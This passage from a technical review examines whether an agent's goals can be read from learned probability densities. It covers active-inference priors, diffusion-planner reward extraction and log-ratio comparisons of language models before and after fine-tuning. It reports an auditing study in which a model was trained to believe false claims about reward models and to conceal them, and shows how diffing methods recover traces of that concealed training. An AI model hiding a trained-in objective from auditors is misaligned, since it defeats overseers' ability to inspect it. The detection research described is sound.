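Reweighting by return cannot tell a good decision from a lucky one. Suppose that base behaviour chooses equally often between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. At a temperature of 1, the sure reward has a weight of *e*, or about 2.7, while the average weight of the gamble is

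$$0.1 \times e^{5} + 0.9 \times e^{0} \approx 15.7$$

Gambles therefore make up about 85% of the density of rewarding trajectories. The reweighting changes the odds as well as the agent's choices. The gamble pays off in 94% of the trajectories where the agent takes it, although its true chance of paying off is 10%.

Levine describes this as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for using it. An agent that planned on this assumption might take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. The optimisation problem behind *p*\* involves the same assumption, because it allows all distributions, including ones that no policy could produce.

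The size of the distortion depends on the temperature. Rosas and colleagues show that, at high temperatures, this kind of weighting makes a gamble worth roughly its mean plus its variance divided by 2*T*. At a temperature of 10, the gamble above is worth as much as a sure reward of about 0.63, so it correctly ranks below the sure reward of 1. As the temperature falls towards zero, its worth rises towards 5, its best possible outcome. A low temperature therefore concentrates the density on the luckiest trajectories when outcomes depend on chance, and on the best ones when they don't.

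The known repair is to keep the odds fixed and let only the policy change. Among the distributions that some policy could actually produce, one looks for the closest to *p*\*, as measured by the KL divergence. Levine shows that the Bellman equation then uses the ordinary average over next states:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = T \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(Q(s,a)/T\right)$$

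where π₀ is the base policy and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. The gamble's weight is now exp(0.5), or about 1.6, and the agent takes the sure reward 62% of the time.

After the repair, the log ratio no longer gives a trajectory's return. The agent gambles 38% of the time, compared with 50% under base behaviour, and the odds of winning are the same in both cases. The log ratio is therefore about −0.28 for both winning and losing gambles, although their returns are 5 and 0. It now measures the quality of the choice, regardless of luck. This is probably more useful for working out what the agent is aiming at, but an inspector has to know which version of the density the agent has learned.

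Levine's repair applies when the probabilities are known. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) considers agents that have to learn to control an unknown system. It identifies a shortcoming in Levine's framing and proposes a modification called K-learning.

*U* largely avoids the distortion because Noel and colleagues train the network to minimise mean squared error, which pulls its output for each observation towards the average of that observation's targets. When actions have random outcomes, the network would be a safer guide than the uncorrected density. The distortion hardly arises in mountain car, because the simulator adds no randomness to the car's motion after an episode starts.

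### Rewriting a return as a log probability

There is a much quicker way to get a density over trajectories, which Da Costa and colleagues use for their preference distribution: leave out base behaviour altogether. On a finite set of trajectories, this gives *q*(τ) = exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*, where *Z* is now the plain sum of the exponentials. The return of a trajectory is then log *q*(τ) plus a constant, and the expected return under any distribution *p* is

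$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[R(\tau)\right] = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau) \log q(\tau) + \log Z$$

Rosas and colleagues credit this rewriting to Ortega and Tishby (2016) and to Wentworth (2021). Since log *Z* is the same for every policy, an agent that maximises its expected return also minimises the average of −log *q*. In coding theory, this average is the expected length of the trajectory's description under a code based on *q*, which gives shorter descriptions to trajectories with higher returns. Each additional unit of return shortens the description by about 1.44 bits.

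One can rewrite any return on a finite set of trajectories as a density, whether the agent wants to reach the flag, avoid it or drive in circles. Calling a learned prior a density therefore rules nothing out, and anyone who knows *q* knows only what they could have learned from *R*. This suggests an objection to the whole density reading, that the density is just a new label for the return. Rosas and colleagues regard their framework as neutral between active inference and standard reinforcement learning. They also show that one can exchange beliefs and desires in other ways without changing an agent's choices.

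The objection is correct about the rewriting itself, but a new form can still be useful if it lets people do things that were difficult before. A density over trajectories lets them do at least two such things.

First, one can sample from a density. A person who can't make sense of a function over thousands of trajectories may learn a lot from looking at twenty drawn from *p*\*. Sampling also helps with the calculations. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* expresses the solution to a control problem as an average over random paths. *Constrained stochastic optimal control with learned importance sampling* uses a similar formula, in which the desirability of a state is an average over the paths the system might take without control, so one can estimate it by simulating base behaviour from that state many times. The formula holds only if control carries a low penalty in the directions where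 the noise is strong.

A density over trajectories can also include conditions that no map of single states could express. Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, describe a robot on a grid that must spend at least half of its route in a shaded area. Whether a square is acceptable then depends on the rest of the route. Ding and Xue multiply the density of each trajectory by 1 if it meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments, every trajectory their method produced satisfied the conditions, while at least 60% of those from competing methods broke them.

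This ability requires a lot of computation because *Z* is a sum over all possible trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with length. Ding and Xue call exact sampling intractable in practice and approximate it by repeatedly running a solver to find a trajectory that satisfies randomly chosen constraints.

The second use is comparison. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every value by ten without changing the best policy, so a difference in the size of two agents' values means little. But two distributions over the same trajectories have a definite KL divergence, and an inspector can compare either with recorded behaviour.

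The inspector can learn about goals from the comparison only if they know the base behaviour independently. Otherwise, almost any density is compatible with almost any return. Given a density *p*\* and a return *R*, one can always propose a base behaviour proportional to *p*\*(τ) exp(−*R*(τ)/*T*), which makes them exactly consistent. In the corridor, for example, direct runs could be more common than roundabout ones because of a reward for speed or because of random stepping. Watching the robot before training would settle the question.

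The claim that a learned prior approximates a density of rewarding trajectories can be tested if the base behaviour is measured. For mountain car, one could record many runs of a fixed driving policy and count how often the runs that reach the flag pass through each combination of position and velocity. If *U* were a density map, it would resemble these counts, with high values around the valley floor. If it is a backward factor, a *U* trained on the same runs should instead resemble these counts divided by how often all the runs pass through each combination. Noel and colleagues report no such test, but their Bellman targets give strong reason to expect the second result.

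## Priors fitted to demonstrations and rewarded sequences

An agent can get the visit frequencies missing from *U* by fitting a distribution to recorded runs that a person supplies or the agent collects itself. These runs still reflect habits and circumstances as well as goals, and how much this matters depends on what the method records.

### Demonstrations by an expert

Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, fitted a goal prior to demonstrations of the mountain-car task. Their agent received only noisy readings of the car's position and had to infer its velocity. It first learned from a random driver's runs to summarise the situation in a hidden state of eight numbers. The researchers then drove the car to the top by hand five times, each from a different starting position, and extracted from these runs a distribution over the hidden state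 for each moment of the episode.

To choose actions, the agent simulates random action sequences and prefers those whose hidden states match this distribution. The sequences that scored best reached the top. A policy network trained on the same score reached the top from any starting position.

The prior is broad early in the episode and narrow at the end, around the state in which the car is on the mountain. Çatal and colleagues compare this to a sparse reward at the end of the run. This suggests reading such a prior by looking for the moments at which the demonstrations agree. But the agreement is informative only if the demonstrations vary in other respects. The five runs began in different places, which alone would make the prior broad early on. If they had all begun on the valley floor, the prior would have been narrow there too, and the valley floor might have looked like a goal.

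The eight hidden numbers also have no obvious meaning, but the agent's decoder can translate them into positions, so a person could plot the preferred position against time.

Çatal and colleagues built a second prior from reward alone, a bell curve around the hidden states in which the car is at the top after time step 100. They say that finding a prior that matches a reward is equivalent to learning a value function. This is only loosely true, because a value function would rise along the whole route, while their bell curve marks the end of it.

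Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, wanted a prior that would also help along the way. They object to using one preference for the whole episode, which they call a global preference, because the car has to drive away from the flag before it can reach it. They replace it with a local preference, the probability of the next observation given the current one. A neural network learns this from 5,000 pairs of successive observations taken from expert runs. Its logarithm then serves as a reward for each step:

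$$R_t = \log \tilde p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + I_t$$

where *o* is an observation and *I* is an information-seeking term. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise this reward. The method is therefore a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour.

On mountain car, agents with a handwritten global preference learned very little, while agents with the local preference learned the task. On cart-pole, the global preference only slowed learning. The information-seeking term made little difference on any task, perhaps because the expert data had already removed most of the need to explore. Shin and colleagues' method did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on both mountain car and cart-pole. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their method on mountain car and better on cart-pole.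 Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that learning can be unstable.

The local preferences in a prior can be drawn as arrows showing which step the expert takes from each state. Suppose an expert robot in the corridor always walks from square 1 to the charger on square 4. The prior then gives each step a probability of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the reward for stepping onto the charger is the same as for stepping onto square 2. Only the fact that the arrows stop at square 4 suggests that it is special. If the expert had a habit of stepping back once from square 3, the prior would favor that step too. An arrow diagram for mountain car would clearly show how the expert drives, but a person would have to work out why.

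### Preferences learned without reward

An agent can also fit a prior to its own behaviour, with no expert and no reward. The simplest method is to count how often it observes each outcome. In a version of the game Frozen Lake, the agent moves around a three-by-three grid that contains a Frisbee and a hole. It observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. For each time step, it keeps a count for each score, starting at 1, and adds to the count for the score it observes. Its preference for a score is that score's share of the total count.

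An agent that falls into the hole cannot leave, so it observes the negative score until the episode ends. If each observation adds 1 to a count, five such episodes raise the preference for the negative score at the later time steps from 1/3 to 6/8. The agent then seeks out the hole. Agents that happen to find the Frisbee first learn to seek it by the same process. In another set of simulations, the agent had to learn how the grid worked while learning its preferences. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

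These counts fit in a small table of scores and time steps, and anyone who saw it could predict that the agent would head for the hole. But the table contains no information about what the designer wanted, since the hole-seeker and the Frisbee-seeker have the same design and differ only in their early experience. Comparing the prior with base behaviour wouldn't help, because the prior is a copy of the agent's earlier behaviour.

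Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, apply a similar idea to an agent's senses, as a model of how infants begin to act on purpose. Their simulated agent learns a density over its own sensations, which they call a *self-prior*. They keep it separate from any preferences that the agent needs for survival by multiplying the two:

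$$\tilde p(o^E, o^I) = \tilde p(o^E)\, \tilde p(o^I)$$

Here *o*ᴱ stands for the observations that matter for survival and *o*ᴵ for those that can vary safely, such as touch on an arm. When a sticker appears on the agent's left arm, the sensation is improbable under the self-prior, and the agent reaches for the sticker with its right hand.

The self-prior describes what the agent's body usually feels like and contains no entry for reaching or for removing stickers. The goal arises from the mismatch between this description and the present sensation, together with the agent's predictions about what its hand can do. A different history should produce a different goal, so an agent that had always worn a sticker would treat a bare arm as the problem. The self-prior is therefore better for predicting what will disturb the agent than for listing what it wants.

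### Storing the paths that lead to reward

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, use reward only to choose the training data. Their example is a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle has to return a ball that bounces around a box. They moved the paddle at random for 21,280 frames, then kept only sequences that ran from one hit to another without a miss. They trained the model on 1,024 of these frames, just under 5% of the total.

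This filtering is the strictest form of the reweighting by return described in the previous section, since each sequence is either kept or discarded. The researchers also know the base behaviour, because they generated it. The kept sequences are thus literally samples from a density of rewarding trajectories.

The model that stores them is a *renormalising generative model*. The name comes from a technique in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, reconstructed the procedure from the published equations and the original code, which differ in places. It works as follows:

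1. The program groups parts of the image that tend to change together.
2. Within each group, it gives every distinct pattern a number. If a pair of pixels shows (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, the program records 1, 2, 2, 3.
3. It counts which number follows which. Where the same pattern has had several successors, it puts them in separate tables, and a variable called a *path* selects the table.
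4. The pattern numbers and paths become the data for the next level, which samples them at longer intervals and repeats the procedure.

A state in this model is an index to something that happened in the training data. At the top level of the Pong model, each state is an *event* that lasts four frames. The 1,024 frames contain 256 events, and the model stores 233 distinct ones. Each event has at most three possible successors. Building the whole model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer.

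A person can list and read this model's transitions between events. There are at most 699, and the model can expand each event back into frames of the game, so each entry can be watched as a short clip. Friston and colleagues started from the events that contain a hit and worked backwards, repeatedly finding the events that can lead to them. From nearly every event, a hit was at most 16 events away. The agent plans with the same backward search and avoids events from which it can't reach a hit in time. In their demonstration it never missed the ball, even though the researchers made its movements slightly unreliable.

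Complete paths are harder to list than transitions. If every event had three successors, there would be about 43 million ways to continue for 16 events. Most events in the Pong model have only one successor, so the real number is far smaller. But a game with more branching would soon produce more paths than anyone could read.

Unlike a density, the model also leaves out how common alternative continuations are relative to each other. It puts alternative successors in separate tables, so each has a probability close to 1 within its own table. These probabilities show that the ball and paddle can move from one event to either of two others, but not that one continuation was ten times as common. Leaving out these frequencies probably makes the model easier to interpret, because they mostly reflect the random movements of the paddle.

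Its other advantage over *U* is that it separates the goal from the events that lead to it. Events that contain a hit are marked so that the backward search can find them. Zaghw and colleagues similarly distinguish fixed preferences, which are part of the agent's objective, from statistics about outcomes that the agent learns from data. In the Pong-like demonstration they reproduced, rewards and costs have separate data streams from the pixels. An inspector could therefore tell a hit from a position that merely leads to one. But the designer supplied this information, so it was already known that the agent is trying to hit the ball. The model adds detail about how the agent intends to do so.

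Selecting only successes also has drawbacks. The Pong model contains no misses, so an inspector could not use it to learn how the agent would rank two bad outcomes. The model can't gain new states during play, because the program creates them only when it builds the model. On a simplified version of the game Breakout, with 2,048 training frames and some randomness in where the ball appeared, the agent occasionally missed and then had to wait for an event it recognised before it could resume good play. In a game where the ball bounced unpredictably, the selection would keep lucky sequences along with skilful ones.

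It is unclear how far this readability extends beyond small games. The Pong screen has only 12 by 9 locations, and Friston and colleagues chose not to benchmark their method. Zaghw and colleagues translated the code into Python, and their version matched the original on the routines they tested. They point out that this shows the translation is faithful but doesn't validate the framework.

### Planners that generate whole trajectories

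A diffusion model can learn a density over whole trajectories without a list of events. Diffusion models became well known for generating images. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. More precisely, the network learns the direction in which a small change would make a noisy example more probable. This direction is called the *score*:

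$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

where *x* is the noisy example, *t* is the amount of noise and *p*ₜ is the density of examples with that much noise. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps.

In a diffusion planner, *x* is a sequence of future states and actions. Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates the whole sequence by refining all its steps together, rather than choosing one action after another. It then carries out the first action and plans again. To plan a route to a particular place, one can fix the first and last states and have Diffuser generate the rest.

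The planner's density is spread across the weights of a network, so nobody can print it as a table. An inspector can still draw samples and look at them. If the training data consist of ordinary or aimless behaviour, the samples show what tends to happen in the environment, which is the base behaviour. A second network, ρ, can then steer the planner towards reward by adding its own gradient to the score:

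$$s_{\text{steered}}(x,t) = s(x,t) + \omega\, \nabla_x \rho(x,t)$$

The number ω sets how strong the steering is. Adding gradients of logarithms corresponds to multiplying densities, so the steering approximates the reweighting that produces a density of rewarding trajectories.

### Recovering a reward from two planners

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, run the steering in reverse. They take a base planner and an expert planner whose reward is unknown, and look for the function ρ that would turn the first into the second. Its gradient has to make up the difference between the two scores:

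$$\nabla_x \rho(x,t) = s_{\text{expert}}(x,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x,t)$$

If both planners are perfect, each score is the gradient of a log density, so ρ is the log ratio from the previous section, computed here from two trained networks. ρ is unique up to an additive constant.

Real planners contain errors, and then there may be no function ρ whose gradient matches the difference exactly. The slopes could be inconsistent, like a staircase that goes up all the way round and ends where it began. Nuti and colleagues prove that there is still a single best approximation in the least-squares sense, and that functions exist whose gradients come as close to it as one likes. They therefore train a network to minimise

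$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \left\| \nabla_x \rho(x,t) - \left( s_{\text{expert}}(x,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x,t) \right) \right\|^2 \,\right]$$

Training requires no simulator or trial runs. ρ is defined as the average output of a smaller network that scores one state and action at a time, which gives a reward for each step.

The uniqueness result determines the score of a whole trajectory, but not how to divide that score among the steps. The score is relative to the base planner, so any goals the two planners share cancel out. If the base data came from a driver who avoided walls as carefully as the expert, the extracted reward would not reward avoiding walls.

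The main test used mazes in which a planner controls the acceleration of a ball. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained one base planner on trajectories with random starting points and goals, and eight expert planners with one fixed goal each, for a total of 32 experts. They extracted a reward for every expert and repeated the process with five random seeds. To map each reward, they scored short stretches of the base trajectories and gave each cell the average score of the stretches that passed through it.

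The highest point on the map was at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases, while even a guess among the eight goals used in a maze would be right only one time in eight. The rate was 79% in the simpler mazes and 78% in the more complex ones, so longer routes did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The comparison with a base planner probably helped. Both planners have to pass through the same gaps in the walls, so a gap doesn't look like a goal merely because the expert often uses it.

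Nuti and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell expert trajectories from base ones using only the extracted reward. Its accuracy averaged 84%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 65% to 97% across experts. Perfect accuracy may be impossible because some base trajectories happen to go to the expert's goal.

The misses matter more to an inspector than to the researchers, who knew the true goals and could count the errors. An inspector with only one map could not tell whether its peak was among the 22% in the wrong place. A peak in the cell next to the goal would do little harm, but one in another part of the maze could suggest an entirely different purpose.

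Repeating the extraction may not reveal an error, because all the maps for one expert depend on the behaviour of the same two planners. An error in either planner could move the peak to the same wrong place every time, and the inspector would mistake this agreement for confirmation. If each map were right 78% of the time and the errors were independent, at least three maps out of five would be right about 93% of the time, but a shared planner error would break that independence. A safer check would be to use the map to predict where the expert will go from new starting points, then watch whether it goes there.

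A second experiment tested whether an extracted reward could change behaviour. It used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, that have to move forward as fast as possible. These tasks have no goal location to find on a map, so Nuti and colleagues added the extracted reward to a weak base planner and measured how much its performance improved. They also steered the planner with a discriminator, a network of the same architecture trained to recognise expert trajectories, and compared the results.

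| Planner | Robot | No steering | Discriminator | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base planner | HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| | Hopper | 24.7 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| | Walker2d | 28.2 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Medium planner, not used in extraction | HalfCheetah | 59.4 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| | Hopper | 58.8 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| | Walker2d | 96.1 | 96.8 | 102.1 |

The extracted reward improved every planner, including the medium ones, which were not used in the extraction. This is good evidence that it captured something general about moving well and not just the faults of one weak planner. The discriminator hardly helped the weak planners, although it did slightly better than the extracted reward on the medium HalfCheetah planner.

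Most of the gains are small, however. Even after an improvement of 36%, the weak Walker2d planner scored far below the medium planner without steering. Part of the reason may be that steering adjusts what a planner already tends to do, so a planner trained on poor movements has few good ones to choose from. A modest gain therefore shows that the recovered part of the expert's reward is useful for steering, but not how much of that reward the method recovered.

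Nuti and colleagues also applied the method to images, comparing the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful content. The extracted function separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. It gave high scores to harmless images and low scores to violent or hateful ones. The models differed by a preference that people had added on purpose, and the comparison recovered it without labels for harmful content. Language models, which assign probabilities to text directly, can be compared in a similar way.

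The methods differ most in what they leave for a person to inspect:

| Method | What goes in | What it stores | What the prior or reward covers | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred states (Çatal and colleagues) | Five demonstrations, or a reward | A distribution over eight hidden numbers at each time step | States | Where and when the demonstrations agree |
| Local preference (Shin and colleagues) | 5,000 pairs of successive expert observations | The probability of the next observation given the current one | Outcomes, one step ahead | How the expert moves |
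| Preference counts | The agent's own outcomes | A count for each outcome and time step | Outcomes | What the agent will seek |
| Self-prior (Kim and colleagues) | The agent's own sensations | A density over sensations | Outcomes | What the agent treats as normal |
| Renormalising model (Friston and colleagues) | Random play, filtered by reward | Events and their possible successors | Paths between rewards | A list of transitions, with rewarding events marked |
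| Diffusion planner | Recorded trajectories | The weights of a network | Whole trajectories | Samples of typical plans |
| Extracted reward (Nuti and colleagues) | A base planner and an expert planner | A network that scores trajectories | Whole trajectories, with a score for each step | A reward map, with its peak at the true goal in 78% of maze tests |

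## Reading training objectives from language-model probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A language model is therefore a density over trajectories, with the prompt as the starting state and each token as an action. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text and then *fine-tune* it, often with rewards. An inspector who has copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning can directly compute the log ratio of the two probabilities they give any answer, whereas Nuti and colleagues had to recover such a ratio from the gradients of two diffusion planners.

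### The penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, which is usually the language model as it stood just before this stage. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises

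$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\right]$$

where π is the model in training and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the trade-off that defined the density of rewarding trajectories, with β as the temperature, so a large β means that reward has little influence. (In the formula that turned a reward into a goal prior, β had the opposite effect.)

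Both terms are averages over the model's answers, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*(*x*), gives a proper distribution π\*, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\,\right]$$

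Training can't change the first term, so the optimum is the distribution that brings the divergence to zero:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is the old one times exp(*r*/β), normalised for each prompt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories, so the result also covers models that take many steps to finish a task.

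In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior, in the ordinary statistical sense, and the reward as the evidence. They also point to active inference as a related framework. The closest thing to a goal prior in the formula is π\*, the distribution that training pulls the model towards.

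Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this equation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They made the usual assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels from that difference. They could therefore skip the reward model and adjust the language model until the differences between its log ratios matched people's choices. Researchers call β times the log ratio the model's *implicit reward*.

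### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt. The reward for answer A is 0, the reward for answer B is 2, and β is 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 90% | 10% |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| Old probability × exp(reward) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probability after training | 55% | 45% |
| Log ratio | −0.49 | 1.51 |

After training, the model still gives A, the unrewarded answer, more often than the rewarded one. Someone who saw only its final probabilities, or a sample of its answers, would probably conclude that training favoured A. But the log ratios differ by exactly 2, the difference between the rewards.

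As before, the log ratios leave out a constant, so rewards of 10 and 12 would look the same as rewards of 0 and 2. Here the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so log ratios allow comparisons between answers to the same prompt but not between prompts. An inspector could tell from them that training favoured polite answers to a medical question over rude ones, but not that it rewarded medical answers more than legal ones. The inspector would also need to know β to recover the scale of the rewards.

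### How well real training fits the formula

The derivation assumes that training used a penalty, that it reached the optimum, and that the reference model is available for comparison.

Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. In the example, A would fall to 0% and B would rise to 100%. The same would happen if B's reward were only 0.01, so the log ratio would show which answer had the higher reward but not how much higher.

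In practice, training stops long before this collapse, and stopping early may have much the same effect as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance. It adds that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, limits how far the model moves at each step. Together, these limits could act like a single, weaker penalty. Suppose that every update reaches the optimum for a penalty of strength β, measured from the model just before that update. Each update then multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*/β), so *n* updates multiply them by exp(*nr*/β). The result is the optimum for a single penalty of strength β/*n*. Ten updates with β = 10 would turn 90% and 10% into the same 55% and 45% as a single penalty with β = 1.

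Real updates only approximate this formula, but one experimental pattern fits it. Korbak and colleagues mention that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and they list this as something their account does not yet explain. The formula produces this relationship if the rewards of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Average reward then rises by σ²/β while the divergence reaches σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This suggests that the log ratio can remain informative when training stops early, though with an unknown β.

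Reaching the optimum is a more demanding condition, because the optimum specifies a probability for every possible answer and training samples only some of them. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion and would earn a reward of 10 should become about 22,000 times more likely. But if training samples a million answers to the prompt, it has only a 0.1% chance of including this one. If the answer is never sampled, its probability will still change, because the network uses the same weights for all answers, but the change will depend on how the network generalises and not on the answer's reward.

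The choice of reference model determines what the comparison can detect. A comparison with the model from just before reward training isolates the effect of the rewards, while a comparison with the original text predictor also includes the effects of any fine-tuning in between. When Rafailov and colleagues lacked the right reference model, they made a substitute by training a model on the answers that people preferred. This is reasonable for training, but an inspector should avoid it because the substitute already contains some of the preference that the inspector is looking for, and dividing by its probabilities would remove that part.

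Whether current training meets these conditions depends on the model. The reward-recovery experiments described below used an explicit penalty and kept the reference model. Many open-weight models come with a downloadable earlier version, though not always the one from just before reward training. Outsiders can't check the strongest commercial models this way, because their developers keep the weights private and disclose few details about training. The developers have the earlier versions, and some already compare them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card for a technique that exaggerates the differences between two models' token probabilities to bring out rare behaviour.

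### Finding topics in token probabilities

Kocher and colleagues' own method compares two models without generating any answers. Both models read ordinary web text, and at each position the program records the *logit* of every token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. It then subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{FT}}(v \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{B}}(v \mid x)} + c(x)$$

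Here *v* is a token and *x* is the text so far. Because *c*(*x*) is the same for every token at that position, ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by log ratio.

With the settings Kocher and colleagues recommend, the program reads the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it picks the 100 tokens that fine-tuning raised most, then lists the tokens it picked most often. The method needs the logits of both models and works only if they divide text into the same tokens.

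*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that uses no densities. It averages the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. In tests on 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent that saw the results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. However, mixing in unrelated training data removed most of the traces. Another test compared this method with Diff Mining on models that had learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents. The documents were diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text to make the topic harder to find. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an agent given its list made better guesses about the purpose.

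A harder test used a model that other researchers had built for an auditing game. They had trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide this. In the resulting list, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. The table shows some of these tokens and the share of positions at which each was among the 100 most raised.

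| Token | Share of positions | The claim that the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate |
| decimal | 10.8% | Reward models favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
| Swift | 8.9% | Reward models favour a certain risky construction in Swift code |
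| Hindi | 7.7% | Reward models penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |

This is impressive for a program that reads unrelated web pages and asks the model no questions, but the tokens indicate only the topic of a bias, not its direction. "Kotlin" is on the list because of a supposed penalty and "Swift" because of a supposed bonus, and the list doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers could also match tokens to a known set of claims. An auditor without that set would learn only that the fine-tuning had something to do with Kotlin, chocolate and, judging by the most common tokens, AI.

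The results also depend on which texts the auditor uses. With multilingual text, the method found words for colours, which matched a claim that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. With mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. The method could miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances if the auditor's texts contain nothing similar. It also counts only tokens that became more likely, so it may be less useful when training mainly discouraged something.

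Some tokens become more likely after training because of the form of the training data, not the objective of the training. For one fine-tuned model, a group of these tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents it was trained on. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning assigned higher probabilities to "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

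Most of the test models learned from text rather than reward, so the results don't show how well the method would recover a reward. Narrow training may also make the task unusually easy. *Narrow Finetuning* suggests that its traces come from overfitting to data on a single topic, and that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

### Log ratios and rephrased answers

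To test a hypothesis about the reward, an inspector could write a few answers that should score well and a few that should score badly, then compare their log ratios. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that this comparison can give the wrong result when the answers are worded differently from those in training.

The researchers compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add an output layer to a language model and train it to give a score. Both kinds were trained from the same language models on the same preferences. In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which training favoured, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the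 explicit models still ranked every case correctly, but the implicit rewards did so in only about 2% of cases.

Guessing would be right half the time, so the implicit rewards had almost completely reversed. Razin and colleagues trace this to how language models assign probabilities. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, which can include those of tokens that would also have fit. Training a model to answer "Yes" might therefore make "Certainly" less likely, even though it means the same thing. An explicit reward model instead scores an internal representation of the answer, which depends more on meaning than on wording.

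The differences were smaller with realistic data. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75% | 65% |
| | Paraphrased or translated answers | 67% | 60% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
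| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97% | 97% |
| | Mathematics from another dataset | 99% | 52% |
| | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

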